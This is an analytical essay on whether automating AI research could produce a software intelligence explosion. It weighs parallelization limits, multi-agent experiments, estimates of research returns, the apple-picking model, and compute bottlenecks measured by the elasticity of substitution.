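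He therefore adds another quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel.

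Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 AI researchers and could usefully employ a million. If the number it has quadruples every year while the number it can usefully employ only doubles, the two numbers are equal after about three years and four months. From then on, the number doing useful work only doubles every year, however many copies the laboratory runs.

What this does to the feedback loop depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

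- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, it makes no difference, and the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

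Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion use the historical relationship between research effort and progress. In Trammell's model, that history can rule out an explosion but cannot establish one, because a shortage of researchers has usually limited technology more than the difficulty of using them all at once. We have hardly any experience of research limited mainly by that difficulty. Chan and colleagues accept that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not apply to extremely large amounts of research labour.

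Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, and that the switch from people to AI could raise the ceiling a lot at the start. AI researchers could also work on raising it further. His argument therefore does little to weaken the modest conclusion. It is more of a problem for the strong one, which depends on the ceiling rising for as long as the process lasts.

### What is different about copies

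Some of the problems of running a large human team would be much smaller for AI. A new employee may need months to become useful, but a new copy can start with everything the original knew about the project. Copies can also share code and experiment records without explaining them to one another, and they are unlikely to leave and start a competitor.

A laboratory could also copy its best AI researcher instead of hiring average ones. That would greatly raise the average quality of its staff, but not the quality of its best researcher. If progress depends mostly on a few excellent people choosing the right direction, adding 100,000 copies may help less than one would expect.

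The main disadvantage of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the flaw in an experiment. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three will miss it 20% of the time, so the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current models, and says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

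He expects the problem to shrink, because developers can change a neural network much more easily than a brain. They could train copies on different material or let them learn from different experiences, until an AI team was more varied than a human one. That seems plausible, but copies are easy to coordinate because they have so much in common, and the more a laboratory varies them, the harder they become to coordinate.

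### What happens when many agents work together?

In early tests, the performance of teams of AI agents has depended heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of agents and tasks, giving every team the same compute as a single agent. On web navigation, where agents can explore different pages in parallel, one kind of team did 9.2% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each decision constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, because the small remaining room for improvement didn't make up for the overhead of coordination.

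That experiment fairly tests whether to divide a fixed budget among several agents, but a company with millions of copies would want to know how much it gains by running more of them. *Agensh* (2026) tested this on five tasks in which agents had to reproduce a complex piece of software. Going from one agent to 128, all using the same model, raised the average score by 9.47 percentage points, a relative increase of about 49%.

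On one of the tasks, reproducing the document converter pandoc, the experiment used up to 1,024 agents. After six hours, a single agent's program passed 33.89% of the tests. With 128 agents the figure was 50.94%, and with 1,024 it was 55.06%, about 1.6 times the single agent's score. The first seven doublings of the team added an average of 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three added an average of 1.4.

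Those figures probably make large teams look worse than they are, because the last tests to pass are likely to be the hardest. Adding agents can also save time without raising the final score. *AutoScientists* (2026), which studied teams running scientific experiments, projected that nine agents working fully in parallel would reach results of similar quality about 3.25 times as quickly as two. That is fairly close to the 4.5-fold speedup that would match the increase in agents.

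*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on four tasks. On one optimisation problem, their average best score was 21% higher than a single agent's. But the extra agents brought no gain on the task closest to real AI research, improving the training of a small language model.

Progress in that study also tended to level off as the agents' working sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. When a communicating team continued its existing sessions for another 30 proposals per agent, it gained only 1.4%. Teams did better when their agents periodically restarted without any memory of their earlier work. On one task, where ordinary parallel agents kept improving, a team that did this still finished 15% ahead of them. This suggests that some of the limits on today's teams come from how people set them up, and would ease as methods improve.

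None of these experiments can settle whether Trammell's ceiling exists. For example, *AIRA_2* (2026) ran between one and eight agents on AI research tasks for up to 72 hours, and fitted a formula that predicts their performance from the number of agents and the time. The formula fits the results closely, but it builds in the assumption that performance approaches perfection as the number of agents grows, however little time they have. Trammell denies this, and results from at most eight agents can't show what would happen with millions.

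Larger experiments need a lot of compute. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran more than 8,000 agents for a total of about 95,000 hours, but had enough compute for only one or two runs per task with teams of 100. On one programming task, a team of that size needed 40 chips to run the agents and another 100 to score their work, all at once for 12 hours. Large teams were also awkward to coordinate. The agents shared a forum, and agents in small teams could see a list of every post. Teams of 64 or 100 wrote thousands of posts, so their list showed only the newest 100 and any that an agent hadn't read.

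Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each population makes in the same time. The test should also show how better coordination tools change the results. Existing experiments are small versions of this test, and so far they suggest that returns vary greatly between tasks and fall as teams grow.

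### Is ten times more the reverse of ten times fewer?

We can also estimate the effect of more labour without experiments with agents. If having a tenth as many researchers, or slower ones, would hold AI progress back as much as Chan and colleagues think, then having ten times as many, or faster ones, should speed it up a great deal.

Greenblatt and Lifland explore this question in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) by imagining three companies with the same total compute.

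| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody better than today's median | Similar to a future frontier company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

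SlowCorp has as much compute for its week as NormalCorp has for its year, so if labour hardly mattered, they would make equal progress, which seems absurd. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as big as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to improve algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is twenty times. These estimates already allow for large losses, since AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that someone has solved the problem of copies thinking alike.

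The argument rightly counters the idea that labour is irrelevant once compute is fixed. But adding researchers need not speed up research as much as losing them slows it down. Suppose a project has ten separate tasks and takes one day with one researcher on each. If nine of the researchers leave, the project takes ten days. If ninety more join and nobody can divide the tasks any further, it still takes one day.

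The same can happen with speed. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and five days of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think ten times slower, the project takes 55 days, or 5.5 times as long. If they think ten times faster, it takes 5.5 days, which is only 1.8 times as fast.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a similar example of a farm that grows wheat with land and water. A hundredth of the water would greatly reduce the harvest, but a hundred times as much would hardly increase it. They doubt that this makes much difference for AI, because the compute used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012 without either people or compute becoming useless. This is a reasonable reply, but the field had 12 years to adapt to that growth, and AI labour might arrive much faster.

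They also imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do. The aliens could argue, for the same reasons, that faster researchers would make little difference. They would be wrong, because a fiftyfold speed-up would let them do research as fast as we do. Unless we have evidence that extra labour stops helping right at the human level, we should expect a speed-up to help us about as much as it would help the aliens.

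This argument is strong against a sudden cut-off at the human level but much weaker against returns that fall gradually. If each tenfold increase in labour brings a smaller gain than the one before, then the aliens, humans and any faster species would all lose more from a tenfold cut in labour than they would gain from a tenfold increase, without any of them being at a special point.

Greenblatt and Lifland's exponents fall in this way, from 0.7 below today's scale to 0.3 above it. With these exponents, a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would keep a fifth of its output, and one that hired ten times as many would only double its output. To compensate, they give AutomatedCorp fifty times as many researchers as NormalCorp and SlowCorp a fifth as many, but they don't make a similar adjustment for speed. Most of the disagreement about their twentyfold guess should therefore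 be about how much thinking fifty times faster helps researchers who have no more chips than before.

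## Do discoveries get harder faster than AI researchers multiply?

Progress at a laboratory running millions of AI researchers could still slow down if each discovery took much more work than the last. Discoveries usually get harder as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in several industries. It is the source of Thorstad's figure that research on computer chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep Moore's law going.

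This figure helps sceptics of an intelligence explosion less than it seems to. An eighteenfold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had done the research themselves, and a chip with twice as many transistors did the work of twice as many researchers, the workforce would have doubled every two years. A doubling every ten years was enough to keep progress steady.

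There are two reasons not to rely on that result. It is based on transistor counts, so Thorstad's objection that computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent applies here too. Chan and colleagues also point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. A feedback loop that added only researchers would gain less from each doubling of researchers than from a doubling of total spending.

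Chips may also be an unusually good case. *Compilers*, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, improved much more slowly. *Why AI may not foom*, an old forum post, cites an estimate that all the compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made one typical kind of program run 3.3 times as fast and another 8.1 times as fast, which is two or three doublings. If compiler research grew tenfold over that period, software quality doubled less often than research effort did.

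The same post ranks the possible improvements to an AI by value for effort, best first, and divides them into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. An AI that is twice as good does research twice as fast, so if each tier is twice as hard as the one before, every doubling takes the same time. If each tier is three times as hard, progress slows down, and if it is only one and a half times as hard, progress speeds up. An explosion is therefore possible even if discoveries get harder, as long as the difficulty less than doubles from one tier to the next.

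### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this, which comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. Chan and colleagues use it in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is research effort. The equation is easier to read if we divide both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

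growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, as in Greenblatt and Lifland's exponents of 0.7 and 0.3.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 0, they don't get harder, and a team of fixed size can improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same team's yearly percentage improvement halves each time the software doubles in quality. If β is 2, it falls to a quarter with each doubling.

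Better algorithms don't create more human researchers, but when research is fully automated, more efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, so E doubles when A doubles. Chan and colleagues expect that a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even at today's pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

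Under full automation, then, each doubling of A has two effects. The harder discoveries divide the growth rate by 2^β, and the larger workforce multiplies it by 2^λ. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, express this as a ratio:

r = λ ÷ β

If r is above 1, the loop accelerates. If r is below 1, it fades.

Researchers can estimate r from history without knowing λ or β separately. Software quality grows at a constant rate when E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when quality doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. So if progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues show. The figure of about five for chips is an r calculated this way.

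Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can otherwise differ widely. For chips, λ is roughly 1 and β roughly 0.2, so λ/β is about 5 and Ord's r is about 1.8. The two are identical whenever β is 1, which makes the difference easy to miss. From here on, r means λ/β.

### An accelerating loop and a fading one

Chan and colleagues work through a case in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first five doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the original pace takes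 about five weeks.

Two months after that, the equation gives infinite software quality, because all the remaining doublings fit into those two months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. Their calculation needs r to hold up for nine doublings, a roughly 500-fold gain in efficiency.

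Suppose instead that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. Each time the software doubles in quality, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, but the harder discoveries halve it, so the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the next three take 5.5, 6.8 and 8.4 months, and the first nine take almost nine years in total. The workforce doubles with each doubling of software quality, but it would have to grow 2.7-fold to keep progress steady.

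Even this fading loop produces much faster progress than no loop. With the same β and a research staff that never grew, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and nine doublings would take 192 years. Laboratories have so far avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

### How a fading loop can start with a jump

Both cases begin at today's pace, which assumes without reason that the AI researchers initially do only as much work as the people they replaced. If one company could run millions of AI researchers, research effort might multiply within weeks of full automation, before the software had improved.

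If the workforce in the fading loop, with r still at 0.7, becomes thirty times as large at the start, progress immediately becomes 30^0.7, or about 11, times as fast. That is a small increase in workforce compared with going from thousands of researchers to millions. The first doubling then takes less than two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each doubling still takes 1.23 times as long as the last, but the first year contains almost ten doublings, the number that would take three years and eight months at today's pace. Doublings take 4.5 months again after about a year and a half, and they keep getting longer from then on.

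An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress could still be extraordinarily fast for a year. Someone living through that year would find it hard to tell whether the acceleration was self-sustaining, except by noticing that each doubling took longer than the last.

Most of the jump disappears if λ is low, meaning that extra researchers mainly get in each other's way. With Greenblatt and Lifland's λ of 0.3 for very large workforces, thirty times as many researchers make progress less than three times as fast. If β is still 1, the burst ends after about two doublings, which take a little more than four months instead of nine.

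Progress also doesn't jump if the AI workforce only matches the human one. *Why AI may not foom* imagined an AI as productive as all the world's AI researchers together, arriving after 80 years of research. In its first year, it would add one year of research to the existing 80, and by the post's estimate its software would take around 58 years to double in quality. That figure comes from measuring software quality by the years of work that went into it, which nearly rules out rapid progress by assumption. Still, replacing a workforce with an equally productive one does change very little at first.

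### How large is r for AI?

The best-known estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models. If those estimates are right, the loop would accelerate in all three fields.

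But the uncertainty is very large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1. To see how much this matters, assume β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, with no jump at the start.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.54 times as long | 33 years |
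| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 9 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months |
| 3.21 | 22% as long | under 6 months |

We can't determine from the data which of these rows we are in. The data somewhat favor acceleration, but the method allows both six months and 33 years for the same amount of progress, so it is not much help for planning.

Part of the problem is that research effort is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers on each subfield in a large database of academic publications, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. Counting papers sensibly gives more weight to productive researchers, but it misses work from outside the subfield. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision research. Paper counts also miss the discoveries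 that laboratories don't publish.

Leaving some research out of the count doesn't necessarily distort r, because r depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how much there is. If the uncounted research grew at the same rate as the counted research, the estimate would still be right. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research inside companies. If so, an estimate based on companies alone overstates the growth in effort and understates r.

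They also tried such an estimate, using OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, with compute weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, in line with their shares of the research budget. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. That gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

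Even that number depends on which estimate of efficiency one uses. Cunningham and colleagues list several, from a threefold gain a year for pretraining to a tenfold gain for all the methods that go into a model. With the same growth in effort, a tenfold gain would raise r from 0.96 to 2. The choice of estimate alone can therefore change the prediction from a loop that fades slightly to one that accelerates fast.

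It also affects the accelerating case above. Chan and colleagues combine values of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill with a more recent, higher estimate of the pace of progress. If progress starts at a threefold gain a year, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months, and the 17 months become 29. But if progress really is as fast as the newer estimate, r is probably higher than Ho and Whitfill found, which would shorten the time again. Mixing the two sources could therefore make the estimated time too short or too long.

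### Did better ideas cause the progress?

A more serious weakness is that compute grew enormously during the years these estimates cover. If some improvements only worked because models were getting bigger, some of the progress attributed to research came from more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that pretraining methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at a small scale. For the same research effort, using the small-scale figure would make the estimate of r less than half as high.

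With a roughly fixed stock of chips, r would probably be lower than in the historical data for this reason alone. Fixed compute might also limit experiments. Under one simple assumption about this limit, Ho and Whitfill would divide all their estimates by three, which would put them below 1.

Some omissions may instead make estimates of r too low. Most estimates count only improvements in pretraining, not those in post-training or in the tools that models use. If the same research effort also produced those gains, it achieved more than the estimates measure.

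Existing estimates of r also measure only training efficiency. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Ord says that a model in which AI labour grows because each AI needs less computing power to run describes a "labour explosion", since none of the AIs has to become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world.

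Ord thinks such a model gives roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably choose the most helpful mix of improvements. That is reasonable if greater intelligence helps research a lot. But if r measured gains in intelligence instead of efficiency, the historical figure might be lower, since intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency. Ho and Whitfill mention both possibilities and don't claim to know which matters more.

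### Why r does not settle the speed

The λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' calculation is suspiciously high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Extra researchers might occasionally help each other that much, but the usual assumption, which Ord also states, is that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. The experiments with teams of AI agents give no reason to think that AI is an exception.

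Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. They explain that there is too little data to estimate λ and β well separately, but hope that the ratio between them, r, is more reliable. This is a fair defence of r, which is enough to tell whether the loop accelerates, but not how quickly, because the speed-up with each doubling depends on the difference between λ and β.

Suppose we halve both numbers, so that λ is 0.7 and β is about 0.5. The ratio, r, is still 1.39, but each doubling now takes 87% as long as the last instead of 76%, and progress takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast. Reaching that speed takes 17 doublings, a roughly 130,000-fold improvement in efficiency, compared with about eight and a half doublings, or less than 400-fold, in the original calculation. Because the loop needs so much more improvement, it is more likely to run into a limit first.

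A lower λ would also shrink the initial jump. Thirty times as many researchers would make progress more than a hundred times as fast if λ were 1.40, but only 11 times as fast if it were 0.7. The 17-month estimate understates the speed of progress by leaving out this jump and overstates it by using an implausible λ. These errors might roughly cancel out, but only by chance.

### How large could the explosion be, and how long could it last?

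Two reports from Forethought address this question. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that a growing AI workforce could overcome diminishing returns, even as software discoveries get harder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's estimates imply that progress in AI software, like progress in chips and agriculture, would not accelerate if research effort stayed the same. Any acceleration has to come from better software adding to the workforce.

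In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how far the process would go. Their answer depends on three uncertain quantities: how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how large r is, and how far today's software is from the best possible. They give about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They measure a year of progress by the recent pace of chips and software combined, so software alone would have to produce gains that have come from both.

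These are judgements, not measurements, and they apply only once AI has automated the research. Under the equation alone, a loop with r above 1 reaches infinity, but Davidson and Houlden's most likely outcome is several years of progress in one year. The difference comes largely from the third quantity, which is how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. Even a rapidly accelerating loop stops at that limit, and a high r mainly determines how soon it gets there.

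Three years of progress in one year would count as an intelligence explosion. Whether it would also produce AI far above human ability in general depends on how much three years of progress improves AI, which the equation doesn't cover.

### What if AI only picks the low-hanging fruit?

All these models describe the state of AI software with a single number, so a hundred small adjustments count the same as one profound idea if both make training equally efficient. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) use two numbers in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* and get quite different results.

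They picture AI research as an apple tree, with a human and a robot picking from it. The human can reach every apple, while the robot is fast and cheap but can only reach the low ones. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and H and R are the amounts of picking the human and the robot have done, then

share of apples left = h × e^(−H−R) + (1 − h) × e^(−H)

The robot's work appears only in the first term, so no amount of it makes any difference to the high apples.

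Suppose the tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low enough for the robot to reach. The robot working alone would pick 90% of the remaining low apples each month. It would get 54 in the first month, about five in the second and almost none after that. A human working alone would pick 20% of all the remaining apples each month. The human would get only 20 in the first month but would overtake the robot's total in the fifth. Two robots would pick about 59 apples in the first month, only five more than one robot.

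AI agents seemed to fit this picture in spring 2026, when Cunningham and Shetty wrote. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training program over two days. Around 20 helped, and together they cut the training time needed to reach a set level of performance by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but they were things like adjustments to the training method's settings.

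A public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible allows a more direct comparison of human and AI contributions. Over 77 records since May 2024, contestants reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. People developed a training method called Muon that cut the time by 21% in one step, and other developers have since used it in some very large models. AI systems helped with four of the recent records, and the two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1% each.

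That comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because it started after people had already made most of the big savings. In the model, an agent that starts from a well-optimised program has fewer improvements left to find. Agents beat the best human work on other tasks. One system made a piece of low-level code used in biology more than 15% faster than any human version, although the experts who had set the task said that it used a similar strategy to the best people and executed it better.

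Cunningham and Shetty estimate that what agents could find is worth between a week and a month of professional work. They stress that an agent might save a laboratory a month of human work the first time it runs on a program, but that running it again on the same program won't save another month.

If this is how AI contributes, a better AI model brings a one-off gain, after which people again make progress at their old rate. Most models of the feedback loop assume instead that progress becomes permanently faster. The next AI model can make slightly harder discoveries, which brings another jump. These jumps would be hard to see in practice, because companies release models so often and because each deep human discovery puts new discoveries within AI's reach.

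The loop can still sustain itself in this model if there are enough apples just above the robot's current reach. Each generation of AI has to find improvements that extend the robot's reach by more than the previous generation's improvements did. If we measure reach by METR's time horizon, each doubling of the horizon has to enable research that produces more than one further doubling.

AI can solve harder problems now than it could in the spring. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was hard to prove by any human standard, although a proof is easier to check than a new way of training large models. Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to be among the hardest parts of AI development for agents, because testing changes at full scale is expensive.

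Once AI can do everything a human researcher can, it can make every discovery that people can, and human researchers no longer have an advantage. The model therefore mainly describes the period before full automation and is not an objection to an explosion afterwards. But it does show a problem with using history to predict what happens after full automation. The estimates of r come from decades in which people made shallow and deep discoveries together. If AI uses up the shallow ones first, the discoveries that remain when it takes over the rest of the research will be harder than those estimates imply.

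## Can more thinking make up for limited computing power and data?

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but research takes both thinking and experiments. Full automation would multiply the thinking without adding any chips. The fifth premise is that research would speed up anyway, because better thinking could make up for missing data and for experiments that a laboratory doesn't have enough chips to run.

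Compute is currently growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on it is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But if the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold within months, compute growing at that pace would still fall far behind.

### How easily can thinking replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If we set today's compute, thinking and research output each to 1, the standard formula is

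research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two halves are weights, and they mean that both inputs matter equally at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/elasticity.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

research output = 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/thinking)

With compute still at 1, ten times as much thinking raises output to 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As thinking grows without limit, 1/thinking approaches zero but 1/compute stays at 1, so output can never more than double.

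If the elasticity is above 1, output has no such limit. At an elasticity of 2, a hundred times as much thinking raises output thirtyfold. The table shows how much the elasticity matters when compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
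| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The limit applies to the speed of research, not to how far it can go. A laboratory working at 32 times today's speed would make a year's progress in less than two weeks, which would easily count as an intelligence explosion, whereas merely doubling today's speed would not.

Neither speed would last, because discoveries get harder, and nothing offsets this once extra thinking stops adding to research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with fixed compute and an elasticity below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as the field advances. They find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed staff of humans could produce an intelligence explosion by themselves.

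At an elasticity of exactly 1, the loop accelerates if r multiplied by the weight on thinking is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use a weight of about a third, which is why allowing for compute divided their estimates of r by three.

Sceptics often borrow an elasticity from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to five or six times its present speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates imply limits of about 2 to 100 times the present speed. It also notes that these estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas millions of AI researchers might change it several thousandfold. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model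 first, which has no equivalent in a factory. The manufacturing figures show that a limit is possible, but they are a poor guide to where it would be.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

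The method relies on changes in price. As chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. If compute per researcher rises by 2% for every 1% fall in its relative price, the elasticity is 2. If the company keeps the same proportions whatever the price, the elasticity is zero.

Whitfill and Wu first measured research compute directly and found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking could easily replace compute. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments it could support at the size of a frontier training run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

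The same growth in compute can let a laboratory run more tests or fewer, depending on whether useful tests must grow along with frontier runs. Suppose a useful test takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run, and a laboratory has enough research compute for 100 tests. A few years later, its research compute has grown fourfold, but the compute for a frontier run has grown sixteenfold. The laboratory can now run 400 tests if they can stay the same size, but only 25 if each must still take 1% of the compute of a frontier run.

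The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Chan and colleagues point out that if experiments do have to grow, better algorithms don't solve the problem. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training lets the laboratory run small tests with less compute, but it also lets the laboratory train a better frontier model on the same chips. If a test has to use 1% as many chips as the frontier run, it still needs as many chips as before.

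We can't tell from the data which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, so the second calculation can't show how companies reacted when such experiments became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the calculation's result badly wrong.

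The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, but a fall from above 1 to below 1 reverses the conclusion. Still, 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure which side the true value is on.

### What spending on experiments shows

Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 went to something other than the final training runs of released models. The estimate is rough because it is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when spending for the rest of the year was still a projection.

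Even so, OpenAI evidently thought a great deal of exploration was worth paying for. Thinking might still be able to replace much of it. When researchers are scarce and expensive, running twenty versions of a test can be cheaper than having someone spend a week working out which version is worth running. If AI researchers were cheap and plentiful, it might make sense to have them work that out first and run fewer tests. The 90% shows how heavily OpenAI relied on compute at 2024 prices, whereas the elasticity describes how that reliance would change if thinking became almost free.

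Better thinking could also free compute for final runs. If AI researchers needed only half the exploration to learn as much, the share of compute left for final runs would rise from 10% to 55%. The laboratory could then train its released models with 5.5 times as much compute without buying more chips, though it could only do this once.

Companies behind the frontier offer a rough test of whether knowledge can replace experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. Denain and Wu therefore expected them to spend a larger share on final runs, but the results were inconclusive. MiniMax did spend a larger share, while Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would have been about 12%, although that figure is probably too low because the total still includes the cost of researching them.

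OpenAI has begun to shift compute towards thinking. Cunningham and colleagues quote its report that the share of research compute it uses to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI didn't report the starting share, so the share could still be small, but the company clearly found more AI labour worthwhile.

### Did past improvements depend on bigger models?

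Limited compute might also slow progress even if experiments required no compute. Some algorithms improve performance substantially only in large models, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could discover them and gain little.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual improvements and compared the compute each needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, including the gain from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one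 another.

The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, reaching 29-fold at the higher of the two performance levels they compared. Most other changes since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size they tested.

Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or nearly twelve doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from the transformer and from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, both of which matter more at larger scales. At the smallest scales, total progress over the decade might have been only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in chips.

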